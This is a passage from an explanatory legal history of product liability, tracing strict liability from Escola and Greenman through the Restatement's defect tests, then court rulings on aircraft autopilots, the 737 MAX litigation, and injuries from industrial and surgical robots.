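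Other courts followed at different speeds. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how even New York's intermediate appeal courts both helped and hindered the change. Massachusetts did not give up privity in negligence cases until 1946. In Britain the House of Lords reached a similar rule in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), where a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. Lord Atkin did not overrule *Winterbottom*, explaining that Wright's contract to repair the coach had not brought him into a close enough relation with another firm's driver.

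### Liability without carelessness

MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, so Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Myths of MacPherson*, call it a myth that the decision was an early form of strict liability. Carelessness inside a factory was difficult to prove, and courts had to decide what to do for people who could not prove it.

In California, a waitress, Gladys Escola, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a restaurant refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it deeply. She could not say what the bottling company had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), most of the judges upheld the verdict in her favor under *res ipsa loquitur*, although the bottle had left the company's control, because she had evidence that nobody had mishandled it after that.

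Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but for a different reason. If a jury could find a bottler negligent whenever a bottle burst, however good its inspections, the bottler was already liable without fault, and he thought the court should say so openly. He argued that the maker was in the best position to prevent defects, and that customers could not inspect for them. An injury could ruin the victim, while the maker could insure against it and spread the cost over everyone who bought the product. Greenleaf's objection that a carrier could not insure against such injuries no longer applied.

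No other judge joined Traynor's opinion, and for some years lawyers made more progress with contract law. A seller impliedly promises that goods are fit for ordinary use, and a buyer can sue for breach of that promise without proving carelessness. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a New Jersey man bought his wife a Plymouth. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed and she hit a wall. The damage was so bad that no one could identify the defect, and the trial judge threw out the negligence claim. The state's supreme court nevertheless held Chrysler, the manufacturer, to the implied promise, though Mrs Henningsen had bought nothing from the company. The court also refused to enforce the small print disclaiming that promise.

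Suing in contract had its own difficulties, such as the buyer's duty to complain promptly. William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. While he was using it as a lathe, a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak screws that held parts of the machine together. He waited more than ten months to notify the manufacturer, which argued that this was too late for a warranty claim. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, held that the delay did not matter. A manufacturer was strictly liable in tort if it put a product on the market knowing that people would use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product then injured someone.

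The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, adopted much the same rule in 1965. William Prosser, a torts scholar who had campaigned for strict liability, led the drafting. Under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user must pay for the physical harm it causes. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and had no contract with the user, so long as the product arrived without substantial change. Courts did not have to follow the section, but most states adopted it or something close to it within about a decade. It left open whether bystanders could sue, and California allowed them to in 1969.

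### What counts as a defect

Much then depended on the word "defective". Courts came to recognise three kinds of defect, and the Institute's 1998 revision defined each of them.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. MacPherson's wheel is a good example, assuming Buick meant its wheels to be made of sound wood. The plaintiff can compare the broken item with the drawings or with others from the same line. Liability for this kind of defect really is strict, because the maker's care is irrelevant.

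A design defect is in every unit, because the maker built the product as planned and the plan was unsafe. Courts had no sound unit to compare it with, so they needed another test. The notes to section 402A supplied the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with ordinary knowledge, would expect. The test works well for a bottle that explodes, but badly for the strength of a car's frame in a crash at a particular angle, because ordinary buyers expect nothing definite about that. It can also excuse an obvious danger, even one that would be cheap to remove.

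The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with the cost of making it safer. Suppose a stronger steering bracket would add $5 to each of 100,000 cars, or $500,000 in all, and would prevent ten injuries costing $80,000 each. The injuries would cost $800,000, more than the stronger bracket, so the weaker one is a defect. If the stronger bracket would prevent only three injuries, costing $240,000 in total, the weaker one is not a defect. In practice the figures are estimates, and courts also consider factors that are hard to price, such as whether the change would make the car less useful.

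In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader, California allowed plaintiffs to use either test. Once the plaintiff had shown that the design caused the injury, the maker had to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states leave the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who usually has to propose a reasonable alternative design. Lawyers commonly explain negligence in a similar way, by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, which is largely why Gifford sees a return to fault here. Plaintiffs have since used the design tests in suits against Tesla over its driver-assist system.

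A warning defect exists when the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with reasonable instructions or warnings and did not give them. Courts usually ask what the maker knew or should have known when it sold the product, which again resembles negligence. A maker generally need not warn of an obvious danger, and a warning does not necessarily excuse a design that the maker could have made safe at a reasonable cost.

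## Aircraft autopilots: the pilot stays responsible, 1947 to the 2020s

After most car accidents, a court could consider the driver's mistakes and the car's defects separately. This was harder with an autopilot, because the machine flew the plane while a pilot sat at the controls and could take over. American judges mostly saw the autopilot as part of the pilot's equipment, and they expected the pilot to use it with care, watch it and correct it. Had they seen it as a substitute for the pilot, they might have looked first to its maker.

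### What an autopilot does

An autopilot keeps an aircraft steady by measuring how far it has strayed and moving the controls to bring it back. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of who took the blame as flying became automatic, traces the device to Lawrence Sperry, who first flew one successfully in 1913. Sperry's autopilot relied on gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around them. If the nose dropped, the device sensed the angle between the aircraft and the gyroscope, and an electric motor pulled the control cables until the aircraft was level again. It corrected pitch and roll but not the swing of the nose to left or right.

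Later autopilots could also hold a chosen height by sensing air pressure, or follow a radio beam. In 1947 an American military transport flew from Newfoundland to England and landed there, following instructions on punched cards. Time magazine reported that most of the crew had little to do and played cards or read. But none of these devices could detect other aircraft.

### The danger to people below

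American law already had a strict rule that could apply to aircraft. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a New York garden, and the crowd that rushed in after him trampled the vegetables. He had to pay for the crowd's damage as well as his own, partly because he could not steer. In the 1920s and 1930s several states made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground however careful they had been. In 1938 the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts called flying "ultra-hazardous", because even the best aeroplane was "so incapable of complete control" that it might crash despite every care in building, maintaining and flying it. Elish and Hwang quote this description but attribute it to a judge.

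The landowners who compared locomotives to tigers had made much the same argument. For aircraft, the argument depended on poor control, which autopilots helped improve. As flying became safer, most American courts moved to negligence for damage on the ground, although the Institute kept strict liability in its second Restatement. The strict rule protected only people on the ground, so it did not apply to the early autopilot cases, which were about people in the air.

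### A fighter under robot control

On 18 July 1947 an Army "Black Widow" fighter hit a light aeroplane, an Aeronca Cub, over Wauseon, Ohio, instantly killing the Cub's owner and pilot, Walter Hyde, 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, an 18-year-old high school student. The claims went to court under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that allows suits against the United States for its employees' negligence. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed of the federal district court for northern Ohio found that the fighter had been "under robot control" at 220 miles an hour.

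The Army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He never saw the Cub, and he did not learn what had damaged his own plane until he returned to base. At that speed the fighter covered nearly a mile between looks, a calculation Freed did not make. Freed found overwhelming evidence that nobody had kept a proper lookout and that the fighter had broken the Civil Aeronautics Board's safety rules. He wrote that for those in charge of a plane under robot control, the duty to keep a constant lookout "is unavoidable". He thought this especially clear on an established airway, where the fighter was flying.

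Freed awarded $6,500 for the loss to Hyde's father, a retired veterinarian whose accounts and farm Hyde had helped look after. He added $2,800 for the Cub and $10,582.50 for the death of Kyle, who had helped her mother at home and shared her earnings with her family. The government owed the full $19,882.50 because the pilot was its employee.

Freed cited precedents on how to value the two deaths but none on whether an autopilot made any difference. He apparently thought the answer too plain to need an analogy. He did not discuss the autopilot's design or its maker. He described the fighter itself as "totally oblivious" to the danger it posed, but the duty he enforced belonged to the people in it.

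### Fault for leaving it off

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed as its pilot tried to land through the turbulence behind a large jet without using his autopilot. The plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for giving the pilot improper instructions. According to Elish and Hwang, the federal court in Maryland found that the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence, and held that the crash resulted from the pilot's decision not to switch it on and his misuse of other instruments. In 1981 a federal court in Washington state decided a similar case the same way. The pilot had changed course to avoid bad weather, flown into cloud without his autopilot and gone into a spiral.

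Under *Brouse* and *Klein*, a pilot can be careless with the autopilot on or off. The two rulings are consistent if an autopilot is equipment that is good at holding a plane steady but useless at spotting traffic. The government had to pay because of the pilot's carelessness in *Brouse*, but in *Klein*, where the people accused were its controllers, the pilot's carelessness spared it from paying.

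### An autopilot that nobody could explain

Airline passengers were in a better position than private pilots, because courts treated an airline as a common carrier, like a railway. On 13 March 1961, an American Airlines plane from Los Angeles was approaching its cruising height of 27,000 feet when a crew member switched on the autopilot's altitude hold. It pushed the nose down instead of keeping the plane level, and the copilot disengaged it at once. The movement seemed slight in the cockpit but was more violent at the rear of the plane, and the jolt threw a passenger, Marion Nelson, about and injured her.

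The altitude control had also malfunctioned the day before. Mechanics did not know why, so as a precaution they replaced one component, the amplifier computer. Before the next flight the flight engineer tested the autopilot more thoroughly than usual, and it worked. After the accident mechanics replaced more parts, but on a test flight the following day the plane pitched up and down severely about thirty seconds after a pilot engaged the altitude control. No witness knew what the defect was.

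In *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1968), the California Court of Appeal, in an opinion by Justice Christian, reversed a judgment for the airline, which a judge sitting without a jury had found was not careless. Elish and Hwang present this as a strict liability case, but the court decided it under *res ipsa loquitur*. The airline accepted that the doctrine applied, so the malfunction itself was evidence of negligence. The airline could rebut that evidence either by identifying a cause for which it was not to blame or by showing such thorough care that the accident must have had some cause nobody could have prevented.

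American Airlines had proved that the crew flew carefully and checked the plane carefully before take-off, but it had called no one from the ground crew to testify. The flight engineer admitted that his check would reveal most malfunctions but perhaps not all. A mechanic might therefore have installed the new computer badly or skimped on earlier servicing, and the airline had offered nothing to rule this out. Christian found no evidence about the maintenance at all, though BLG's *Cleared for Take-Off* (2018), a law firm's survey of these cases, describes the decision as finding possible errors in it. He contrasted the case with *Roberts v. Trans World Airlines*, where the airline had offered evidence of an innocent cause and the jury had found in its favour. American Airlines might also have won if its mechanics had testified and the judge had believed them.

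The Nelsons' lawyers argued for strict liability, but Christian refused to consider the argument because nobody had raised it at trial. A California statute required carriers to provide safe vehicles and did not accept "any degree of care" as an excuse for failing to do so, which is close to the guarantee New York's judges gave railway passengers in *Alden*. Christian also rejected a claim that the airline should have flown the plane without passengers after changing the computer. He compared replacing a standard part to replacing a tyre, after which nobody makes a test flight.

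Passengers on international flights have needed such arguments less. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made the airline liable for injuries in an accident unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent them, and capped what it owed. The Montreal Convention of 1999 removed that defence for damages up to a fixed sum. Above that sum, the airline can still avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent.

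### Suing the maker

On 1 December 1959 an Allegheny Airlines plane hit Bald Eagle Mountain near Williamsport, Pennsylvania, killing everyone aboard except one passenger. The representatives of the pilot and three other crew members sued the Bendix Corporation over an unguarded button. Elish and Hwang describe the case, *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (1962), as a suit against an autopilot maker, claiming the crew had unknowingly switched the autopilot off. But according to Judge Northrop's opinion, the button belonged to a compass whose controls sat beside those of the autopilot. Pressing it while the plane was banking could make the compass misread briefly. The plaintiffs argued that someone had accidentally pressed it during the landing approach.

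Northrop dismissed the claim without a trial. He reasoned that even if Bendix had designed the button carelessly, the later negligence of two other people superseded Bendix's. An unknown person, not Bendix, had built this particular switch without a guard, perhaps from a drawing in a Bendix manual that warned of accidental operation, and then someone in the cockpit had pressed it. Northrop also noted that a warning lamp stayed lit for five to fifteen seconds after anyone pressed the button, and that the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had.

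Northrop took the main comparison from a dynamite case. The manufacturer had not warned that it was dangerous to load a freshly drilled hole before the rock had cooled, but it escaped liability for a worker's death because the blasting foreman already knew. Northrop thought an airline crew knew its equipment just as well, and that an unguarded button was no more unreasonable than an unguarded door handle in a car. Cardozo had protected MacPherson because a car buyer would use a wheel without testing it, but the maker could expect a professional pilot, like the foreman, to understand the danger.

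Elish and Hwang describe *Federal Insurance v. Piper* as the exception, in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against a maker because its autopilot had malfunctioned. But the case of that name concerned a crash outside Wadesboro, North Carolina, and the alleged cause was a defective air duct or hose to the engine, not an autopilot (*Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp*, 1972). The Fourth Circuit, not the Tenth, heard the appeal and affirmed the trial court's decision (*Federal Insurance Company v. Piper Aircraft Corporation*, 1973).

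A genuine Tenth Circuit case about an autopilot began with verdicts for the makers. The plaintiffs in *Moe v. Avions Marcel Dassault-Breguet Aviation* blamed the autopilot's design, among several other possible defects, for a crash near Denver in April 1977. Two later cases in BLG's survey also show how claims against makers fail:

- In *Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), an Army-type transport dived into a field in heavy rain and killed all 21 people aboard. The plaintiffs alleged that the autopilot had gone into a mode that limited the pilot's control without warning him. The court excluded their expert's evidence about the autopilot. Other evidence pointed to bad loading, turbulence, and the pilot's walk to the toilet, which moved the plane's centre of gravity further out of limits.
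- In *Glorvigen v. Cirrus* (2012), a private pilot lost his bearings in poor weather and crashed. The plaintiffs argued that the maker should have trained him to use the autopilot to get out of trouble. Cirrus accepted that it had a duty to warn of dangers, but persuaded Minnesota's appeal courts that this did not include a duty to teach buyers to fly proficiently.

Passengers made a similar complaint about training after an Asiana Airlines jet struck the ground while landing at San Francisco in 2013, killing three people. They sued Boeing as well as the airline. BLG found no court decision from that litigation recognising a duty to train.

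### The two federal rules

Two American aviation rules help to explain why pilots did so badly. One, which has stood for decades, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and ... the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. The other, as Elish and Hwang quote it, required autopilots in small aeroplanes to be designed so that the pilots could quickly disengage them or one pilot could overpower them by hand. A similar rule applies to airliners.

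Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, a plane had to remain safe if its autopilot failed during climb, cruise or descent and the pilot took three seconds to act after noticing. The allowance was one second during manoeuvres and the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported either figure.

Together, the rules require the maker to ensure that a pilot can take over, and the pilot to do it. If a pilot had the three seconds and reacted badly in the fourth, the autopilot met its standard and the pilot didn't. This is hard on pilots, because researchers on cockpit automation have found that attention and skills decline during hours of watching a machine. A court can use these safety rules to decide what a careful pilot or maker would have done, but the rules don't determine who pays damages, and an injured passenger can still sue the airline or the manufacturer.

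### The liability sponge

Elish and Hwang conclude that pilots remained responsible even as machines took over more of the flying. They call the human operator a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures that also involve designers, managers and regulators. They found a similar pattern in the history of cruise control. In 2015 they predicted that driverless cars would probably not cause a legal crisis, because courts would fit them into existing law as they had autopilots. They disliked that prospect and wanted the law to reach the engineers behind the software.

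Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the human, she argued, takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447. Over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up and stalled the plane, and all 228 people aboard died. The French investigators also mentioned training and the feedback the aircraft's systems gave the crew. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had started replacing the tubes on other aircraft.

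The thesis is strongest when the pilot or the pilot's family sues. In *Goldsmith* and *Klein*, the plaintiffs lost because the people in the cockpit were found at fault. The thesis is weaker when passengers or strangers sue, because the pilot's carelessness then makes someone else liable. In *Brouse*, the government paid all the damages for an accident blamed entirely on its Army pilot. Elish writes that her article is about cultural ideas of blame, not legal liability, so it cannot settle who pays.

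Pilots' families have also won against aircraft makers. *North American Aviation v. Hughes* (1957) was a federal appeal about a jet crash with no autopilot at issue. The jury had blamed the machine and awarded the dead pilot's widow and son $125,000. Judge Lemmon began with the words "Man or machine" and asked which was responsible, an either-or question that Elish and Hwang think is too simple for automated aircraft.

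The Paris Court of Appeal has since rejected the usual account of Flight 447 too, convicting Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. The court found them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court based its ruling, which reversed a 2023 acquittal, on known icing of the tubes and inadequate pilot training. This was a criminal case, so the fines do not measure what the families were owed. The conviction also came almost seventeen years after the crash, whereas Elish's claim was mainly about the first weeks and months, when reporters need a cause and the pilots' actions are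 the easiest to describe.

### The 737 MAX

The manufacturer Boeing has made the largest payments over automated flight. A Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, MCAS, software that Boeing had added to prevent stalls, pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false sensor reading. MCAS worked only while the pilot was flying by hand, so it was not an autopilot in the ordinary sense. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that a crew would recognise and counter a false activation within seconds.

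Because the pilots did not know the system existed, they could not properly supervise it, as the two federal rules expect. Elish had described a similar case, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The blame fell on the manufacturer, which she thought was partly because the technician could not have known.

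Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that MCAS had contributed to both crashes. In November 2021 it accepted liability for compensating the Ethiopian victims' families, who gave up their claims for punitive damages in return, so the later trials were about how much it owed. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports the awards. The first civil trial, in November 2025, ended with $28.45 million for a victim's widower. In May 2026 the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, won $49.5 million. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish-born United Nations worker (see also CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that at that trial his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

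These outcomes count against the claim that operators always bear the liability for automation. But they are weak legal authority, because Boeing had conceded the point and no jury had to decide whether MCAS was a defective design or how much the pilots' reactions mattered.

### The cases that never reached a judge

La Télé reports that nearly all of the dozens of other 737 MAX suits settled, on terms that remain confidential. If Boeing had also settled the last few, the law reports would contain almost no record of the most expensive automation failure in aviation.

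Settlement has long been common in air crash litigation. *Aviation Law*, a law review note, attributes the very large number of settlements before trial to the difficulty of proving what went wrong. A crash destroys much of the evidence, and two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that electronic faults are harder to trace than mechanical ones. A manufacturer has good reason to settle quietly if its design was bad and the flight recorder survived, but it has reason to go to trial if it can point to a pilot's mistake. Published decisions would then overrepresent careless pilots relative to defective autopilots.

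It is unclear how much settlements distort the picture. The same lawyers said that plaintiffs hardly ever win against autopilot makers, and that companies such as Honeywell fight every case and rarely settle. If so, settlements hide less than one might expect, at least for those firms. But AVweb's *Manufacturer Wins in Lawsuit Stemming from 1999 Crash* reports that the industry believes the opposite, that makers rarely win. S-Tec, the maker in that case, won by showing that its autopilot was not in use when a Beech Bonanza crashed.

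Since 1994 a federal statute has also barred most suits against makers of small aeroplanes and their parts once the plane or part is more than 18 years old. After a crash involving an autopilot past that age, the plaintiff can therefore be left with only the pilot, the owner or the mechanic to sue, even if the maker would have been liable had the autopilot been newer.

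## Industrial robots: one more factory machine, 1979 to the 2020s

When robots began to injure factory workers, workers' compensation laws already barred most American workers from suing their employers. Injured workers and their families therefore sued the companies that had made or installed the robot, and those companies blamed the employer or the worker. The employer usually decided who went near a robot, what training they had and whether it was switched off first.

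The robots in these cases were programmable machines, often a single large arm, that repeated a fixed series of movements such as lifting or welding. Most could not detect a person in the way. Factories put fences round them and fitted the gates with interlocks, switches that stop the machine when someone opens the gate. Workers who went inside were also supposed to follow a lockout procedure, securing the machine so that nobody could restart it.

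### A storage rack in Flat Rock

Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* names Robert Williams, 25, who died on 25 January 1979 at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, though a Michigan court put his death a day later. Litton Systems had designed and built a storage system for the plant, in which automatic machines fetched parts from racks several levels high. In the popular account, the system was running slowly, so Williams climbed into a rack to get the parts himself, and the arm of a one-ton robot hit him on the head.

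The Michigan Court of Appeals described the accident differently in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), saying that Williams went to the third level to investigate a malfunction and that a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The machine may therefore have been closer to a driverless trolley than to the robot arm most people picture.

His estate accused Litton of negligence in designing, making and supplying the system and in failing to warn him of its dangers. It also claimed breach of warranty and strict liability. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. In 1983 a jury took two and a half hours to find against Litton and awarded $10 million. The two sides then settled for a smaller sum, and Litton did not admit that it had been negligent or that the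 verdict was right.

Litton next tried to make Ford repay it. Ford had agreed to send its workers to Litton's training programmes and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on. Litton said Ford had done neither for Williams. The trial judge let the claim proceed, relying on a case in which the maker of a screw conveyor blamed the employer for insisting on running it without a protective cover.

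Ford appealed, and the Court of Appeals thought the conveyor case was wrongly decided and dismissed Litton's claim. The estate had accused Litton only of its own carelessness, not of responsibility for someone else's. Litton had no right to repayment if it was at fault, and if it could have proved that Ford alone was to blame, it would have won the original trial and had nothing to recover.

Litton took the case to the Michigan Supreme Court, arguing that its claim rested on Ford's promises, so Litton's own fault should not matter. Justice Levin rejected this argument in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989). Courts would enforce an employer's agreement to cover a manufacturer's liability if the wording was clear, but Ford had promised only to take precautions, not to pay if it failed to take them. Reading a promise to pay into the contract would bring back the liability that the compensation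 statute had abolished. The statute also barred Litton from making Ford pay a share. Two justices joined Levin's opinion and three agreed only with the result.

Almost eleven years after Williams's death, Litton was left with the whole cost of the settlement, however careless Ford might have been. No judge in either appeal treated the robot as legally different from a conveyor. The rulings gave robot makers a strong reason to have employers promise in writing to repay them.

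The next death to become famous was that of Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker who went to repair a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, in July 1981. Opening the gate in the safety fence would have cut the power, but he reportedly climbed over the fence and brushed against a switch that started the robot. Its arm pushed him into a machine that was processing gears. Labour officials investigated, and in 1983 Japan's labour ministry added requirements for industrial robots to its workplace safety rules. The main legal response was regulation, whereas Williams's death had led to a decade of litigation.

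### Gates, speeds and sensors

American courts kept treating robots like presses and conveyors. The robot followed its program, so lawyers argued about who should have kept the worker away, whether he knew the danger, and what he was doing when it hit him.

Michael Payne operated a robot that handled aluminium car wheels at the Superior Industries factory in Fayetteville, Arkansas. On the evening of 27 September 1994 he told his co-workers to take a break and stayed in the robot's enclosure. Nobody saw the accident. A co-worker came back and found him pinned between the robot's gripper and a wheel inside a drilling machine, and he died two days later.

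Helen Payne, who represented his estate, sued the robot's maker, ABB, for negligence and for a defective design. She offered no sworn statements from witnesses and relied entirely on facts that ABB had admitted. The Eighth Circuit's *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation, Inc* (1997), a federal appeal ruling, explains why none of these was enough to get her to a jury:

- The robot did not meet an American safety standard on slow-speed operation. But it had been running at full test speed, so the slow setting was irrelevant.
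- A programming error can make a robot move unexpectedly. She had no evidence that one had done so here.
- A robot may move at high speed after a pause, or change its movements without warning on a signal from other equipment. She had not shown that this robot's program or connections allowed either.
- The robot had no sensor to detect people entering its space. On this point the judges relied on an Arkansas case about a press. Knowing afterwards that a safety device might have prevented an accident did not prove that a machine without one was defective.

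Her best argument was the missing sensor. The judges accepted that a jury could consider the lack of a safety device, and that an expert's opinion or proof that the industry commonly used such sensors could have helped her, but she had neither. She also had to rule out other causes, and the obvious one was Payne's own conduct. Superior mainly blamed his inattention in an accident report that ABB's own engineers helped write. The company found that he had gone in without locking the robot out and had run it at full speed, when the factory's rules allowed only 25 percent. Federal safety inspectors had cited Superior for removing safety devices and letting employees into the robot's immediate working area, but withdrew the citation after the company agreed to fix the problems.

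*Payne* is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, and a better-prepared case might have ended differently. Still, it shows how much less help a factory worker had than a passenger. Oliver Sollitt, the Chicago elevator rider, also had little evidence, but the fall itself counted against the building's owner. Payne's family got no such help, and Payne had been in charge of the machine.

The worker in the New York Appellate Division's *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc* (2006) had a stronger claim that someone had neglected safety. In 1986 the German company W+M sold General Motors a gantry loading system, an overhead machine with gripper arms, for its plant in Tonawanda, New York. The system stood behind a fence with interlocked gates that kept people out while it was running. General Motors then added a sliding gate with no interlock. In 1995 Thomas Jones, a tool setter, went inside,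 presumably through that gate. The gripper arms hit his head and pinned him against a pedestal, seriously injuring him. Regulators fined General Motors for the gate and for letting employees work inside the fence while the system was on.

Jones sued W+M, its American sales company, the firms that wired and programmed the system, and the companies that bought part of the business. All of them won without a trial. The firms that supplied only components showed that their parts were sound. W+M showed that the system was safe until General Motors changed it. The judges also held that nobody had to warn Jones of a danger so obvious that he should have known about it.

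Jones's expert did rely on the machine being a robot, arguing that it violated the robotics industry's safety standards. The court answered that those standards did not cover this system and that the design met them anyway. New York courts have since cited *Jones* as an ordinary precedent about component parts, in a suit over paper machinery. The Eighth Circuit reasoned in much the same way about a machine that crimps metal tubes in *Farkas v. Addition Manufacturing Technologies, LLC* (2020). A man whose fingers the machine had badly injured lost because he could not show that it lacked proper guards when its maker sold it, or that the danger was hidden.

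Regulators had found fault with the employers, Superior and General Motors, but under the workers' compensation bargain Payne's family and Jones had lost the right to sue them. The bargain worked badly for both, because they could not prove a defect against anyone else.

### The program that ran the line

Wanda Holbrook's family got further with their claim. She was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. The Western District of Michigan's unusually detailed ruling on her 2015 death, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), describes how the production line worked.

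The line had six enclosed zones, and robots passed hitches from one to the next over walls that could rise and fall. Anyone entering a zone had to press a button at its door, which stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, and then wait for a green light. The rest of the line kept working. On 7 July a robot from zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 for a hitch, could not pull it free, and stopped with its arm across the wall. Holbrook entered zone 150 properly, but then climbed over the wall into zone 140 instead of going out and using that zone's door, so zone 140 still had power and its other wall stayed down.

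She moved the stuck robot out of the way. Sensors in zone 140 then seem to have wrongly registered the fixtures that hold the hitches as empty, which could happen if a hitch shifted by just four millimetres. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there, and the zone 140 robots began to weld. Within hours, someone had reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all the zones she had been working between.

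Her widower, William Holbrook, sued five companies in March 2017 (Law360, *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*). His lawyers argued that the robot should never have been able to reach her, and that the accident itself proved a design defect (Khoury, *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*). The second argument resembles *res ipsa loquitur*. Ventra Ionia was not among the five, though regulators had fined it $7,000 over the failure to use lockout (Food Manufacturing, *Widower sues equipment manufacturers*).

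One robot maker got out of the lawsuit in 2019, after its engineer joined an inspection of the site and swore that none of its robots were near the accident. Butler Snow's *It Wasn’t Me* (2019), a law firm's commentary, quotes the judge's conclusion that a company whose products were not involved owed Holbrook no duty. By September 2021 the only remaining defendants were Prodomax, which had designed, built and programmed the line, and Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered it.

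The main dispute was about the programming. William Holbrook said it was careless to program the machines to shut down one zone at a time. He wanted to sue for ordinary negligence, because Michigan's product liability statute capped damages and replaced negligence claims over products. He therefore argued that software was not a product, and the companies argued that it was.

Judge Hala Jarbou agreed with the companies. The statute defined a product only as including its component parts, so she turned to dictionaries from around the time the legislature passed it, and then to analogy. A Michigan court had once treated a defective modular home as a product, and she reasoned that if a house assembled from many parts was a product, so was an assembly line. The program was an essential part of the line because the robots would not have moved without it. It made no difference that Prodomax had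 finished the programming after installing the line.

The ruling released Flex-N-Gate, which everyone by then agreed had neither made nor sold the line, but Prodomax stayed in the case. Holbrook had climbed a wall, as Urada had climbed a barrier in Akashi 34 years earlier. Prodomax argued that this was misuse of the line, but under the Michigan statute, misuse does not defeat a claim if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it. Jarbou found this misuse foreseeable, mostly because the walls were easy to climb when lowered. Prodomax had also expected workers to climb and had chosen the moving walls partly to discourage them.

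Alexander (2021), a defence lawyer, thinks *Holbrook* was the first decision to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law. The precedent is narrow because it rests on Michigan's broad statute, and because the software ran a physical line that was plainly a product, so Jarbou did not need to decide whether a program on its own would count. Alexander points out that if a person driving a forklift had run Holbrook over, negligence would have been the only possible claim. Replacing the driver with a program changed the kind of claim, even though nobody argued that the robots had made their own decisions.

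### Robots in the operating theatre

Workers' compensation does not stop patients from suing a hospital, a surgeon or the maker of a surgical robot. The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, has less independence than a welding robot. A surgeon moves controls at a console, and instruments inserted through small cuts on the ends of the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient.

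The U.S. Food and Drug Administration drew the first official analogy for robotic surgery, comparing it to laparoscopy, in which a surgeon works through small cuts with long hand-held instruments. The comparison sped up approval. Calo notes that later incident reports included failures that do not generally occur in laparoscopy.

Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania in 2005. The da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages, the staff could not get it working, and the surgeon finished with laparoscopic instruments. Mracek later had severe bleeding, lasting groin pain and erectile dysfunction. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, he argued that the error messages made the defect obvious, so he needed no expert to prove it. Pennsylvania law lets a jury infer a defect from a malfunction, but only if the plaintiff rules out other reasonable explanations.

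A federal judge dismissed Mracek's claim against Intuitive in 2009, and an appeal court agreed the next year. The judges thought the robot was too complex for jurors to identify a defect without an expert. Mracek also had no medical evidence that the breakdown, rather than the operation itself, had caused his injuries. That gap was probably harder to fill, since his injuries are known complications of prostate surgery. A claim can also fail when the plaintiff has an expert. American Machinist's *Expert-witness defect claim not enough* describes a service engineer who lost several fingers in a press brake, a machine for bending metal. His expert, a mechanical engineer, criticised the machine's design and suggested guards, but the claim still failed.

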